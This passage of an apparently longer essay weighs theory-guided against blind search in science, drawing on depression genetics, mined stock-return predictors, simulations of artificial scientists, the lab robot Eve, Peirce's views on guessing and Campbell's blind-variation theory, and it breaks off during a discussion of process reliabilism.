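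Meanwhile, other geneticists had been scanning the whole genome without favouring any gene. In *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium's depression working group compared 688,808 people who had had major depression with 4,364,225 who had not. The 697 associations lie in 635 regions of the genome, 293 of them new. The effects are tiny, and a score that adds up the effects of variants across the genome explains at most 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression.

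### Theory, sample size and strictness

The scans used far more people and a much stricter threshold than the early studies. Either could explain the difference in results, so the comparison doesn't show that blind search works better than search guided by theory.

Sample size explains a great deal. The strongest association in an earlier scan was a variant that raised the odds of depression by 4.4%. Detecting it with 80% power at the 5% threshold takes about 34,100 people. In a review of 103 studies of how genes and environments interact, the median study had 345. A study of that size has about a 6% chance of detecting the variant, and a 5% chance of a false positive if the variant has no effect. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, or a quarter of a bit of evidence. Even a good theory could not have made such results believable. Selective reporting then made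 the field look successful. In the same review, 96% of new findings were significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were.

A blind search with 345 people would almost certainly have missed that variant, which would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing the genome-wide threshold. Much larger scans also found little. One scan of 10,640 Chinese women found two associations. *Genetics of Major Depressive Disorder in a Homogeneous Population with Uniform Phenotyping* reports one new region from 64,941 Dutch participants, about a quarter of whom had had depression. Gray (2026), in *Scientists Studied DNA From 100,000 Depressed Teens*, describes a scan of 106,684 people whose depression began in adolescence or early adulthood, which found 19 regions. These scans covered different populations and kinds of depression, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but unguided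 search needed a very large sample to find more than a few associations.

The stricter threshold put the scans at a disadvantage. A researcher with a list of 16 variants can use a threshold of 0.003, while someone testing a million has to use 5 in 100 million. If the strongest variant had been on the list, finding it with 80% power would have taken about 63,000 people, compared with 172,000 for a scan, so a good theory could have cut the sample by almost two-thirds. The 2019 test used the more lenient threshold for the previously favoured variants and they still failed, so the stricter threshold can't explain why the scans had missed them.

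The 2019 team also compared the two approaches more directly. They tested the 16 strongest regions from an earlier scan on a separate sample, using the same threshold and a single measure, whether a person had ever had depression. Three of the 16 passed, within the range of two to seven that the team expected for such small effects. None of the 16 variants from the older literature passed on that measure. The comparison is slightly unfair to the theorists, because the scan's regions had already passed a test on hundreds of thousands of people. Comparing the 18 genes with all the others in the same data is a better test of theory alone, and it showed no sign that the enrichment was above 1.

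One of the 18, *DRD2*, had the strongest association of all when the consortium tested 18,737 genes in 2025. It is the gene for a receptor that responds to dopamine, another chemical messenger, and in 2019 it had passed in one of two data sets. About 8% of the genes passed the 2025 test, so 18 genes picked at random should include one or two that passed, but they would include the strongest gene only about once in a thousand tries. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than it looks, and the *DRD2* variant that earlier researchers had favoured did not pass in 2019. Still, the consortium found that its associations were concentrated in genes that antidepressants act on. The early theorists were probably right about some of the biology, but with samples in the hundreds they couldn't tell which of their guesses were right.

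### Mining company accounts

Finance allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can apply the same test to candidates from guided and unguided search over the same years. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) tests whether predictors from academic journals hold up better than those a computer finds by brute-force search.

They started with 242 quantities, nearly all of them items from company accounts, such as inventory or debt. They divided each quantity by each of 65 others, and did the same with its change since the year before. After removing duplicates, they had 29,315 ratios. For each ratio, they simulated a strategy that ranked companies by it every June, bought shares in the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth, or the reverse. They kept the strategies whose average return was more than two standard errors from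 zero.

They then matched about 200 published predictors with mined ones that passed this test in the same years the original researchers had studied. To make the returns comparable, they scaled every strategy to earn 1% a month in those years. Afterwards, the published predictors earned 0.53% a month and the mined ones earned 0.51%, so economic reasoning and peer review had added 0.02 percentage points a month.

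The computer also found many of the same ideas as economists. Chen and colleagues looked at the 20 quantities that gave the most significant results between 1963 and 1980. All 20 fitted themes that economists have written about, such as the poor returns of companies that invest heavily or issue a lot of shares. Most of the papers that Chen and colleagues cite for these themes date from 1996 or later, so a computer could have found the patterns in 1980, decades before some of them appeared in journals.

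Even a lenient test mostly kept real strategies here, because many of the candidates were good. In the overfitted backtests, by contrast, strategies that did well on random prices earned nothing later. If all 29,315 ratios were worthless, about 1,300 would still pass the test by luck, and their later returns would average zero. But when Chen and colleagues sorted the strategies into five groups by their returns over the previous 30 years, returns in the lowest group were on average 4.2 standard errors below zero. Luck alone would put them no more than about 1.4 below. (A strategy that reliably loses money is as useful as one that reliably makes it, since an investor can do the opposite.) Nor were these all versions of one strategy, because more than 80% of the correlations between pairs of promising strategies were weaker than 0.25.

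One limit of this result is that most of the evidence comes from strategies that weight all companies equally. When Chen and colleagues weighted companies by size, the returns of the lowest group shrank by 57% in the following year, instead of 17%. Mined predictors were also much weaker after 2004, though published ones weakened too. The published predictors all came from research between 1973 and 2016, so the comparison doesn't cover newer methods.

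The comparison may also be unfair to the academics. Once a predictor is in a journal, investors can trade on it until much of the profit disappears, but nobody had published the mined ratios. If publication reduced the profit from the academics' predictors more, those predictors may have been better to begin with. The search also had some guidance, because accountants had already decided which facts about a company were worth recording. A computer that combined random facts, such as the number of letters in a company's name, would surely have done worse.

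Theory, at least as economists practised it in those years, seems to have contributed very little to the published research. In a leading textbook, John Cochrane recommends looking for predictors that reflect real economic risks, because these should be the most likely to last. When Chen and colleagues classified the predictors by the explanation in the original papers, only 18% rested on risk, while 59% rested on investors' mistakes and 23% had no clear explanation. In the 2024 version of their paper, the risk-based predictors did no better than their mined counterparts, and possibly worse. In a newer abstract, they report that only research not committed to any explanation shows signs of doing better than mining.

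### Learners who choose their own experiments

Geneticists and investors want to find good candidates, but a scientist who wants to understand how something works needs to choose experiments that will lead to an accurate theory. Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman studied this problem with a simulation, which the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) describes in plain terms.

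The simulation contains a community of artificial scientists, or agents, that investigate a world resembling an alien species. Members of the species vary in height, weight, brain size and so on, and fall into several clusters, with bell-curve variation around the centre of each. Every agent is a small neural network called an *autoencoder*, which compresses each observation into a few numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. The compressed description acts as the agent's theory, which is good if the reconstructions are accurate. The agents repeatedly choose what to observe, update their theories, and share observations and theories with one another.

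The researchers compared agents that used different strategies for choosing observations. Some tried to confirm their theory and others tried to falsify it. Some looked for *crucial experiments*, which are observations about which competing theories disagree. Others looked for observations unlike any they had made before, and others chose at random.

Dubova and colleagues then measured how well each theory accounted for the data the agents had collected (perceived success) and for a representative sample of the whole world (actual success). Agents who tried to confirm, falsify or settle disagreements scored well on perceived success, but agents who chose at random scored higher on actual success.

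A simple example shows how unguided search can do better. Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is the square of its speed in tens of kilometres an hour, so a car at 100 km/h needs 100 metres. Two researchers believe the relationship is a straight line. One tests speeds between 40 and 50 km/h, where the theory seems most interesting, and the other picks speeds at random from 0 to 100 km/h. Each fits the best straight line to a large number of results.

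| Speeds tested | Typical error on the researcher's own data | Typical error over all speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 km/h | 0.07 metres | 11.7 metres |
| Random, 0 to 100 km/h | 7.5 metres | 7.5 metres |

The researcher with the narrow range has nearly perfect results but the worse theory, because a short piece of a curve is almost straight and nothing in the data reveals the mistake. The other researcher can see that the line fits badly and has a reason to look for a better theory. In the simulation, agents who followed their theories likewise collected narrower data, which were easier to explain. Sharing results didn't correct the agents, because a community can agree about the same narrow range.

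Trying to falsify a theory can also fail, because an agent that always looks where it expects the largest error can spend most of its time in one difficult part of the space. Its theory then improves there and may get worse elsewhere. Dubova wrote in a comment on a blog post about the work that all three researchers had expected falsification and crucial experiments to win. They ran many more simulations to find out what had gone wrong, but could not find any setting in which theory-guided agents did better.

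### A rematch with models of the mind

Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, did find one. They were following up an early, 2022 version of Dubova's study and wanted a simulated world closer to real psychology. They used four established models of how people sort objects, choose between gambles, name the ink colour of a printed colour word, and switch between tasks. Each model stood in for a human participant. The artificial scientist used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting choices.

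Musslick and colleagues ran every combination of strategy and model 20 times, for a total of 400 runs. Each run began with ten evenly spaced experiments and added ten more in each of 50 rounds. They then measured how well the final theory predicted the results of every allowed experiment. One strategy chose experiments at random. Of the other four, *novelty* picked experiments as different as possible from earlier ones, and *least confident* picked those for which the theory's predictions were least certain. *Model comparison* picked experiments for which two versions of the theory gave the most different predictions, and *falsification* picked those for which the theory's expected error was largest.

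| Strategy | Models where it beat random choice | No clear difference | Models where it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Least confident | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Model comparison | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Falsification | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Falsification did better than random choice on the gambles, where it reduced the error by about 2%. It did worse by about 4% on ink colours and by about a quarter on the other two models. Random choice was therefore safe, though not always the best strategy, and someone who doesn't know what kind of world they are studying has a good reason to prefer it.

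Musslick and colleagues, like Dubova, argue that the losing strategies did worse because they concentrated on a small part of the space. Their maps of the chosen experiments support this, but their statistical evidence is weak. They report a correlation of 0.51 between a theory's error and the variance of the results it was based on. Taken literally, this means that more varied results went with *larger* errors, probably because those of the four models with the most varied results were also the hardest to predict. Variety also can't be the whole explanation, because falsification won on the gambles even though its results varied far less than those from random choice.

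### Random choice from what?

Critics have mostly questioned how far the simulations apply to real science. In *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, Jessica Hullman points out that nobody can sample a space at random without some idea of what it contains. She imagines a researcher who studies how well people read charts. To choose an experiment at random, the researcher needs a list of possible charts, tasks, data and participants, and making that list already requires a theory of what might matter. The experiments in Musslick's simulations had three to six adjustable factors, all of which the researchers had chosen beforehand. A psychologist entering a new field would have to find out which factors to vary, and theory may help most with that.

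The simulated worlds were also simple. Musslick and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four models and that their artificial scientist adjusted only the numbers in a theory whose form they had fixed. It never had to invent a new kind of theory, which is often the hardest part.

The scoring may also have favoured random choice. Both studies judged theories on the whole space of possible conditions, and random experiments sample that space representatively, so the random agents learned from data that resembled the test. Scientists often care more about a small part of the space. Suppose an important effect occurs in only 0.1% of possible conditions. There is a 61% chance that 500 random experiments would all miss it, and a theory that ignores it loses almost nothing on a test that weights all conditions equally. A hunch that led straight to the effect would be worth far more than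 such a test suggests. One of Hullman's readers similarly objected that science aims at useful accuracy and can give up some useless accuracy to get it.

Another reader described a real dispute in which random choice should have helped. About twenty years earlier, economists had disagreed about whether people play games as the theory of Nash equilibrium predicts, with each player making the best reply to the others. There are endless possible games, and each side got experimental results that supported its view by choosing games that suited it. This led to the idea of testing the theory on randomly selected games.

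That remedy requires a list of games but no opinion about which side is right. Hullman suggests something similar for studies of overconfidence, which have used trick questions such as whether Rome or New York lies further south. New York does, though Rome is warmer. Researchers could instead draw pairs at random from all the world's large cities. They would still use theory to decide what to study, but not to choose the examples. This seems more practical than giving up theory, and Dubova herself says it is too early to abandon carefully designed experiments.

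### A robot that chooses compounds

Guided search did better in a drug laboratory. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes Eve, a robot that tests compounds against tropical diseases and can choose which ones to test next.

Eve's usual test relies on engineered yeast. The researchers replaced one of the yeast's essential genes with the malaria parasite's version in some strains, and with the human version in another. A promising compound stops the strains with the parasite's gene from growing but does not affect the strain with the human gene. The yeast test is only a model of an infected person, so the warnings about predictive validity apply to it too.

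Eve can test an entire library of compounds in order, which Williams and colleagues call brute force. It can also start with a random part of the library and retest the compounds that pass. It then fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from the short chains of atoms in its structure. For the next batch, it picks some compounds with high predicted activity and others whose predicted activity is very uncertain. Eve uses the results to improve the formula, then picks another batch. In one trial, it started with 4,800 compounds and then chose three batches of 96.

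To compare the two methods, Williams and colleagues needed thousands of cycles, far more than they could run in the laboratory. They had already tested all 14,400 compounds in one library, so they replayed the search on a computer and looked up each result in their records. They calculated the benefit of choosing compounds as:

benefit = cost of the tests avoided − value of the good compounds missed − cost of the extra cycles

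Researchers found that the best policy for one malaria target was to test between a third and a half of the compound library. Guided search saved money under most of the costs they tried, particularly when compounds were expensive and cycles were fast. They expect larger savings with larger libraries.

Whether guidance pays depends heavily on the value of a good compound. Suppose Eve tests 40% of the library and so avoids 8,640 tests, but misses ten good compounds. If a test costs $1 and the extra cycles cost nothing, guidance pays only if a good compound is worth less than $864. If a test costs $100, that limit rises to $86,400. A company that expects one of the missed compounds to become a successful drug should test the whole library.

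The evidence for Eve's method is narrower than the genetic evidence. It comes from replaying one compound library, using the researchers' own cost estimates, and compares Eve only with testing compounds in a fixed random order. Williams and colleagues did not try ordering the library by chemical variety or by computer simulations of how molecules fit the target, either of which might have done better than random order. The saving of between half and two-thirds is also well below the 90% that Tesla thought theory could have saved Edison.

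Eve's best-known discovery came from an unguided search. The robot tested every compound in a separate library of about 1,600 approved and investigational drugs, because the researchers thought the library was too small to make selecting compounds worthwhile. They found that TNP-470, which others had investigated as a cancer treatment, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. In a follow-up test, the parasite's enzyme was about a thousand times as sensitive to TNP-470 as the human enzyme.

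### When guidance is worth paying for

Eve's formula came from the same kind of tests it was predicting, and each new batch could correct it. The early theories of depression came from a general idea about brain chemistry, and small studies did almost nothing to correct them. The guides' quality, meaning their enrichment, is the most important difference between these cases, but not the only one.

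The cost of each trial also matters. If a share *p* of the candidates are good and each test costs *c*, blind search costs *c*/*p* on average for each good candidate it tries. A guide with an enrichment of *E* reduces the number of trials by a factor of *E*, but adds some cost *g* to each. Guidance is therefore cheaper only if:

*E* > 1 + *g*/*c*

If choosing a candidate takes as much effort as testing it, a guide is worth using only if it more than doubles the success rate of random choice. If choosing takes a hundred times as much effort, the guide has to raise that rate more than a hundredfold. A modern genetic chip reads hundreds of thousands of variants at once, so leaving out the unpromising ones saves almost nothing. Calculating another accounting ratio takes even less work. A clinical trial can cost millions of dollars, so even a guide that is slightly better than chance is worth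 having.

The stricter the test, the less guidance affects what we should believe. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is true, and a guide with an enrichment of 10 raises that to one in 100. On the chemist's test, with its likelihood ratio of 16, the guide raises the share of passing candidates that are true from 1.6% to 14%. On a test as strict as a genome-wide scan with 80% power, more than 99.9% of passing candidates are true with or without the guide. Guidance can still save time there, but the credibility of the results doesn't depend on it. With a weak test, which candidate-gene researchers relied on for two decades, credibility depends heavily on the guide, and it is also hard to tell whether the guide is any good.

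A searcher who doesn't know how good a guide is can alternate, taking one candidate from the guide and the next at random. This never takes more than about twice as many trials as the better of the two methods would alone. Alternating also shows how good the guide is, provided that the test is strict enough that most candidates that pass it are true. If the random candidates pass as often as the guided ones, the theory behind the guide isn't helping.

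## Where does the ability to guess well come from?

If one candidate in a billion is right and a guide raises that to one in a thousand, the average search at one random guess per second falls from about 32 years to 17 minutes. The guide makes each guess a million times as likely to be right, which is equivalent to about 20 bits of information.

Guidance also reduces how much testing each candidate needs. With a base rate of one in a billion, a candidate must pass the chemist's test eight times in a row to have an 81% chance of being right. With a base rate of one in a thousand, three passes give it an 80% chance.

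If four independent hints each make the right answer 32 times as common among the candidates, each provides 5 bits, for a total of 20. A hint that only repeats an earlier one adds nothing. Scientists often seem to have far more than 20 bits of guidance, and philosophers have long wondered where they get it.

### Peirce's physicist

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce raised this question in a 1903 lecture, which Turrisi (2005) quotes in *Peirce's Vera Causa of Guessing*. He described a physicist who notices something new in the laboratory. The positions of the planets might have caused it, or a magic word that the dowager empress of China spoke a year ago. Peirce thought there were "trillions of trillions" of such hypotheses, only one of them true. Yet he said the physicist gets very close to the true one within a dozen guesses.

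If there were a trillion trillion (10^24) possible hypotheses, someone who had tried one a second since the Earth formed would have covered about one in seven million of them. Finding the right one within a dozen guesses would take about 76 bits of guidance. In a 1908 manuscript on FromThePage, a website for transcribing archives, Peirce put the odds against chance at more than a fifty-digit number, equivalent to over 160 bits.

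Peirce concluded that people have an instinct for guessing. Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, describes how Peirce compared people to a newly hatched chick, which pecks at food without first considering every other theory of what to do. Peirce asked why a person couldn't be born with a tendency towards the truth if a chick could. He thought that guesses were wrong more often than right, but that only a few wrong ones usually came before the right one.

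Peirce had rejected this idea in 1883. He objected that if good guesses depended on a special fit between the mind and the universe, guessing would be a deduction from an unstated premise about the mind rather than a valid form of reasoning in its own right.

Peirce's own evidence for the instinct was slight. In 1879 someone stole his $350 watch on a boat from Boston to New York. He lined up about twenty waiters, chatted with each, found no clue, and told himself to pick one anyway. He immediately felt sure which man it was, and later traced the watch to a pawnshop and the theft to that man. A random choice would have been right about one time in twenty, so this success suggests at most 4.3 bits of guidance. Peirce also told the story almost thirty years later, and people rarely tell stories about their wrong guesses.

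Peirce also recalled an experiment with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow. They pressed on people's fingers, varying the force slightly, and asked whether the middle press was stronger or weaker than the others. People who were sure they could feel no difference had to guess, and they were right three times in five. Random guesses would be right half the time, so their guidance amounted to about a quarter of a bit. Paavola takes both cases to show that people use clues they don't notice. That is plausible, but it leaves most of the physicist's 76 bits unexplained.

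### How many hypotheses are there?

The figure of 76 bits depends on how finely we divide the hypotheses, and it is probably much too high. The empress could have said any of thousands of words on any day of the year, so one silly idea supplies millions of hypotheses. But the right idea also comes in many versions. If a lamp is heating the apparatus, the temperature could be rising by one degree or by two. Peirce required the physicist only to come "pretty nearly" to the truth, so every close version should count as a success. If a billion billion of the trillion trillion hypotheses are close enough, the physicist needs only about 16 bits of guidance.

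Peirce also assumed that without an instinct, a physicist would be equally likely to propose any hypothesis. But a blind generator can favor some guesses over others, as the thief favored sevens. A physicist who always starts with nearby objects will seldom consider causes in China, and this habit saves time only if nearby causes are more common. Peirce considered a preference for simple hypotheses but came to think that logical simplicity mattered little, because nature repeatedly proved more complicated than people had supposed. He thought scientists should prefer the hypothesis that the human mind finds most natural.

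Peirce's argument also leaves out partial success, because he counted the physicist's guesses but not the observations that came before them. If the physicist switches off the lamp and the effect disappears, that eliminates the planets, the empress and everything else that doesn't act through the lamp. Eighty yes-or-no results that each halve the remaining hypotheses would be enough to single out one of 10^24.

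Finally, he considered only problems that physicists had solved, and not failures such as Thomson's vortex atoms.

Scientists' guesses are still much better than blind ones, since even a 16-bit advantage makes the right answer 65,000 times as common among them. Paavola objects that "instinct" may be just a name for a process nobody understands, and prefers to explain good guesses by how investigators combine many small clues with what they already know. This seems right, although it raises the question of how they acquired that knowledge.

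### Stored trials

Peirce rejected the idea that people had begun with magic and astrology and gradually learned where to look, because he thought there had been too little time. People had worked on scientific problems for perhaps 20,000 years, and he estimated that even ten times as long was less than a hundred-thousandth of the time that chance would need to produce the first scientific theory.

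This is correct only if a theory must come from one lucky draw. If people can learn one bit at a time and keep it, they can get 76 bits by answering 76 yes-or-no questions, which takes at most 152 trials even if they try both answers to each. As with Arthur's lock, this requires a test that can detect each correct answer separately.

Donald Campbell's explanation of good guessing relies on this kind of accumulation, which he traced back to the first living things. His last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), restated the three claims he had made in 1960. The first was his general claim about blind variation and selective retention. The other two concern the many shortcuts that make a search less blind. These shortcuts contain knowledge gained from earlier blind trials, and each also involves blind trials of its own, in a form that takes less effort.

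*The Development and Functioning of Thought*, a chapter of Cziko's *Without Miracles*, illustrates the last claim with a blind man who has to find his way out of an unfamiliar house. He can feel along the walls, but he risks falling downstairs. A cane would let him explore more safely, and a device that turns distance into sound would let him explore a whole room without moving. A sighted hostage who has just removed a blindfold doesn't know where the door is either, and has to look around for it. Each of them still searches without knowing where the exit is, but better tools or senses make each trial safer or easier.

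Campbell arranged such shortcuts in eleven levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Genetic adaptation | A species acquires a useful trait over many generations |
| 2. Problem solving without memory | A bacterium that is getting no closer to food tumbles and sets off in a new direction |
| 3. Substitutes for movement | A bat uses echoes to find the way out of a cave |
| 4 and 5. Habit and instinct | An animal repeats what worked for it or its ancestors |
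| 6. Thought about visible things | A chimpanzee sees that a stick could reach a banana |
| 7. Thought from memory | A customer in a piano shop imagines where the piano would fit at home |
| 8. Learning from others' trials | Apes avoid places where they have seen the bodies of other apes |
| 9. Language | A bee's dance directs other bees to food |
| 10. Accumulated culture | People build on earlier generations' technology |
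| 11. Science | Researchers test theories and pass on the ones that survive |

Stored knowledge can guide a search by acting as an extra test. Principia Cybernetica Web calls such knowledge a *vicarious selector*, because it rejects bad candidates before the environment does. The customer in the piano shop might imagine twenty arrangements of furniture and reject nineteen before moving anything. Someone who sees only the furniture being moved would think the customer had got it right the first time.

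Peirce's view was closer to Campbell's than the word "instinct" suggests. Peirce used the word for both inherited habits and habits learned from training and tradition, and in 1908 he allowed that the power to guess well might be "derived". Campbell added an account of how people could have acquired this power.

Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, apply the account to scientific hypotheses. An astronomer's new idea is usually about astronomy, which would be very unlikely if scientists guessed at random. Stein and Lipton agree that rules of thumb guide scientists, but argue that most of these rules survived from earlier, blinder trials. They compare the rules to a half-formed wing, which is useless for flying but may have helped an animal trap insects. In the same way, a chemist who wants to explain how a compound behaves may start from the explanation for a similar compound,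 even though nobody developed that explanation for this purpose.

### Could anything refute Campbell?

Campbell's theory can seem to explain too much, because blind guesses fit it and so do well-informed ones, whose information must, on the theory, have come from earlier blind trials. Heylighen openly postulates that every case of guidance must be explainable in this way, and appeals to Ockham's razor, since the alternative would be to assume some further source of foreknowledge, such as God. That argument is a reason to prefer the theory, but not evidence that it is true.

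Campbell called his three claims a "dogma", but *Universal Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Without Miracles*, argues that they are testable, because researchers could discover processes that produce knowledge in some other way. They might have found one in the immune system, which could have shaped each antibody to fit the invader directly. Instead, it produces a great variety of antibodies and multiplies those that happen to fit.

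The three claims differ in how easily they can be tested. The claim about stored knowledge is hard to test because a defender can always credit the knowledge to still earlier blind trials, and few records exist of what our ancestors tried. The claim that every shortcut still contains blind trials is easier to test. CRISPR looks like a counterexample, because a bacterium copies part of its defence from the virus that attacks it instead of trying out random defences. Blind mutation may well have produced CRISPR, but that supports the claim about stored knowledge, not the claim that shortcuts still contain blind trials.

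The claim about present trials is also the weakest when applied to people. Heintz writes that it has received little support from cognitive psychology, and that learning is probably not a process of blind variation and selection. Campbell did no psychological experiments to test the claim and conceded that they would be very difficult.

One difficulty is that the trials may be invisible. Stein and Lipton suggest that a scientist may try many ideas unconsciously, try them consciously and forget the failures, or hit on an idea by luck and invent a respectable justification afterwards. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler gave an example from geometry. A rectangle has one corner at the centre of a circle and the opposite corner on its edge, and the problem is to find the length of the diagonal between the other two corners. The answer is obvious once you draw the other diagonal, because that line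 is a radius of the circle and a rectangle's diagonals are equal. Köhler wondered why anyone thinks of drawing that line before knowing that it will help. Cziko suggests that the mind tries various lines until one works. Maybe it does, but if we explain every sudden insight by unnoticed trials, no report of an insight can count against the theory.

Campbell had a better reply to people who pointed out that scientists' guesses are well informed. He had "no doubt" that most hypotheses were wise, but said that this wisdom reflects what people already know and doesn't explain how they go beyond it. If solving a problem takes 30 bits of information and a scientist's knowledge supplies 20, the scientist still has to find the other 10 by trying about a thousand candidates. Knowledge can therefore leave part of the search blind, though this doesn't show that the blind part is always large or that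 the first 20 bits came from blind trials.

### Blind and sighted ideas

Psychologists and philosophers have argued about how blind creative thought is for more than sixty years. Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), blames the lack of precise definitions and claims that the controversy "simply vanishes" once we have them. Simonton describes each idea by three numbers from 0 to 1, all from the thinker's own point of view:

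- *p* is the initial probability that the person will think of the idea.
- *u* is the idea's utility, or how useful it turns out to be.
- *v* is how much the person already knows about that utility.

An idea is blind if *v* is close to zero. Creativity and *sightedness*, the opposite of blindness, are then:

creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

sightedness = *p* × *u* × *v*

A creative idea must therefore be original, useful and surprising. These are some examples, most of them based on cases that Simonton discusses:

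| Idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving an equation with a known formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A lucky first guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fairly likely idea, with a hunch that it will work | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An unlikely idea, with a similar hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A valuable accidental discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

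The third row shows that an idea can be partly guided and partly blind, which both sides of the debate have sometimes overlooked. But the formulas can't show that creative people search blindly, because they define creativity to include the factor 1 − *v*. An idea whose value the person fully knew in advance therefore scores zero. Simonton admits that the theory now looks like a tautology, though he maintains that it has testable consequences.

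One earlier prediction was that people who produce more work have more successes but not a higher success rate. Several studies have since challenged this. Simonton now thinks the prediction distorted Campbell's theory, which was about passing thoughts rather than finished works.

Critics have mostly asked whether the problem makes useful ideas more likely to occur to someone, not whether the person knows in advance that an idea is useful. Suppose the details of a problem make the right compound ten times as likely to come to a chemist's mind, but the chemist can't tell whether it is right without testing it. The idea is blind by Simonton's definition, because *v* is zero, but directed by the biologist's definition, which Kronfeldner prefers. Both descriptions are accurate, so precise definitions don't end the dispute.

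Kronfeldner also distinguishes between the effects of past and present selection. A bird's wing makes some future changes impossible, such as growing an arm in its place, but this reflects the bird's ancestry, not its current needs. Stein and Lipton's rules of thumb likewise come from past successes. But a scientist chooses which rules to apply by looking at the present problem, and mutation involves no such choice. Heintz gives the example of Newton, who invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics. Calculus then spread partly because it was useful in mechanics, so the same need led to the idea and helped it succeed.

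The critics have the stronger case on this point. But Kronfeldner calls the debate "much ado about almost nothing", because the two sides largely agree about how people think but disagree about whether to call that thinking blind.

### How children find theories

Computer models can make the argument more concrete. In *Theories, imagination, and the generation of new ideas* (Ullman and Schulz, 2015), two cognitive scientists debate whether children could find theories by random search. Tomer Ullman presents a model he developed with Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum.

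Suppose a child plays with nine objects and notices which pairs stick together. A good theory would sort the objects into magnets, metals and everything else, with three rules: magnets stick to magnets, magnets stick to metals, and if one object sticks to another, the second sticks to the first. The child has to discover both the rules and the categories. There are 19,683 ways just to sort the nine objects into three categories.

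The model starts with some theory and proposes a random change, such as adding, deleting or altering a rule. It uses Bayes' theorem to score the new theory by how well it predicts what the child has seen, giving simpler theories a higher prior probability. The model always accepts a change that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a theory that no single change would improve. Because each change starts from the current theory, this is a form of cumulative selection.

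Laura Schulz objects that the space of theories is infinite, even with a preference for simple ones. In her example, a child says that people have to turn off their phones on a plane because it is too noisy to hear during takeoff. This is wrong but a sensible kind of answer, whereas a random search might propose that planes and phones are both made in Ohio, or that planes are big and phones are small. Schulz argues that children use the form of the question to rule out such answers, since "who" calls for a person and "where" for a place. People can likewise suggest names for a new theatre company without first considering the names of bacteria.

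Schulz and her colleagues tested this on children aged four to six. In one case, a ball on a screen either moved smoothly up and down or vanished from the bottom and reappeared at the top. In another, a tone either glided between low and high or jumped from one to the other. The children had to say which of two machine parts caused the effect, one that worked smoothly or one that worked in steps. They had no evidence either way, but they tended to choose the part that matched the effect, even when the experimenter described the effect with a made-up word such as "gazzing".

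This is modest evidence, since each experiment had only 16 children. The children also chose between two answers that the experimenter supplied. Their choices show that they can judge an answer by its form, but choosing between two answers involves at most one bit of guidance, and it doesn't show that children use the form of a question to come up with answers.

Ullman replies that people may generate many hypotheses quickly and be aware only of the good ones. Graphics chips can run many searches at once, about thirty times as fast as an ordinary processor. But a thirtyfold speedup adds only about five bits to the size of the space a search can cover, which makes little difference when the space is huge.

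His other suggestions are more promising. A program can concentrate on changes that would fix the current theory's latest mistake. It can save and reuse useful pieces of earlier solutions, much as Campbell's levels store the results of earlier trials. It can also use a separate set of building blocks for each kind of question, such as one for the titles of romantic films and another for action films. All three make the search less blind, so in suggesting them he concedes part of Schulz's point. Schulz responds that fixing mistakes still depends on data, whereas people treat the question itself as a source of information. Ullman agrees that the models are far from matching children.

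### Babble and Prune

"Babble and Prune", a popular piece of advice for writers and other creative people, treats thinking as a similar two-stage process. You first produce a lot of words or ideas without worrying about their quality (babble), then discard the bad ones (prune). People with high standards often prune so strictly that they have nothing to say. A writer who accepts one idea in a hundred has a 90% chance of rejecting all of the first ten. If the writer accepts one in ten, that chance drops to 35%, so the writer will probably have something to revise.

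The usual objection is that the babble isn't random. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 sequences of ten words, and almost none of them make sense. The sequences that come to mind are already close to sensible speech, because people imitate patterns that they and others have used successfully. On this view, strict pruning also keeps the babble from improving, because a writer who never accepts an idea never learns which kinds of idea are worth having.

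## Can beliefs produced by an unguided process count as knowledge?

Even babble draws on what the writer already knows. The chemist with 1,000 compounds could instead choose one entirely by chance, by drawing its name from a hat. Suppose the chemist draws number 614, one of the ten that kill the bacterium. It passes the test three times in a row, which gives it a 98% chance of working. The chemist correctly concludes that it works.

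The chemist was lucky, and philosophers have long agreed that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives the example of Dylan, a card player who guesses that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts because he is fond of jacks. He is right, but he didn't know what the card was. The chemist's draw was less likely to succeed than Dylan's guess, since only one slip in 100 named a compound that works.

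### The hat and the laboratory

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. This theory is called *process reliabilism*. Perception, memory and good reasoning are reliable, while wishful thinking and guesswork are not. Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests that well over half of the beliefs a process produces must be true.

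Someone who believed in every compound drawn from the hat would be right 1% of the time, compared with 98% for someone who believed only in those that then passed three tests. Whether the chemist's belief is justified therefore depends on whether we judge the draw alone or the draw and the tests together.

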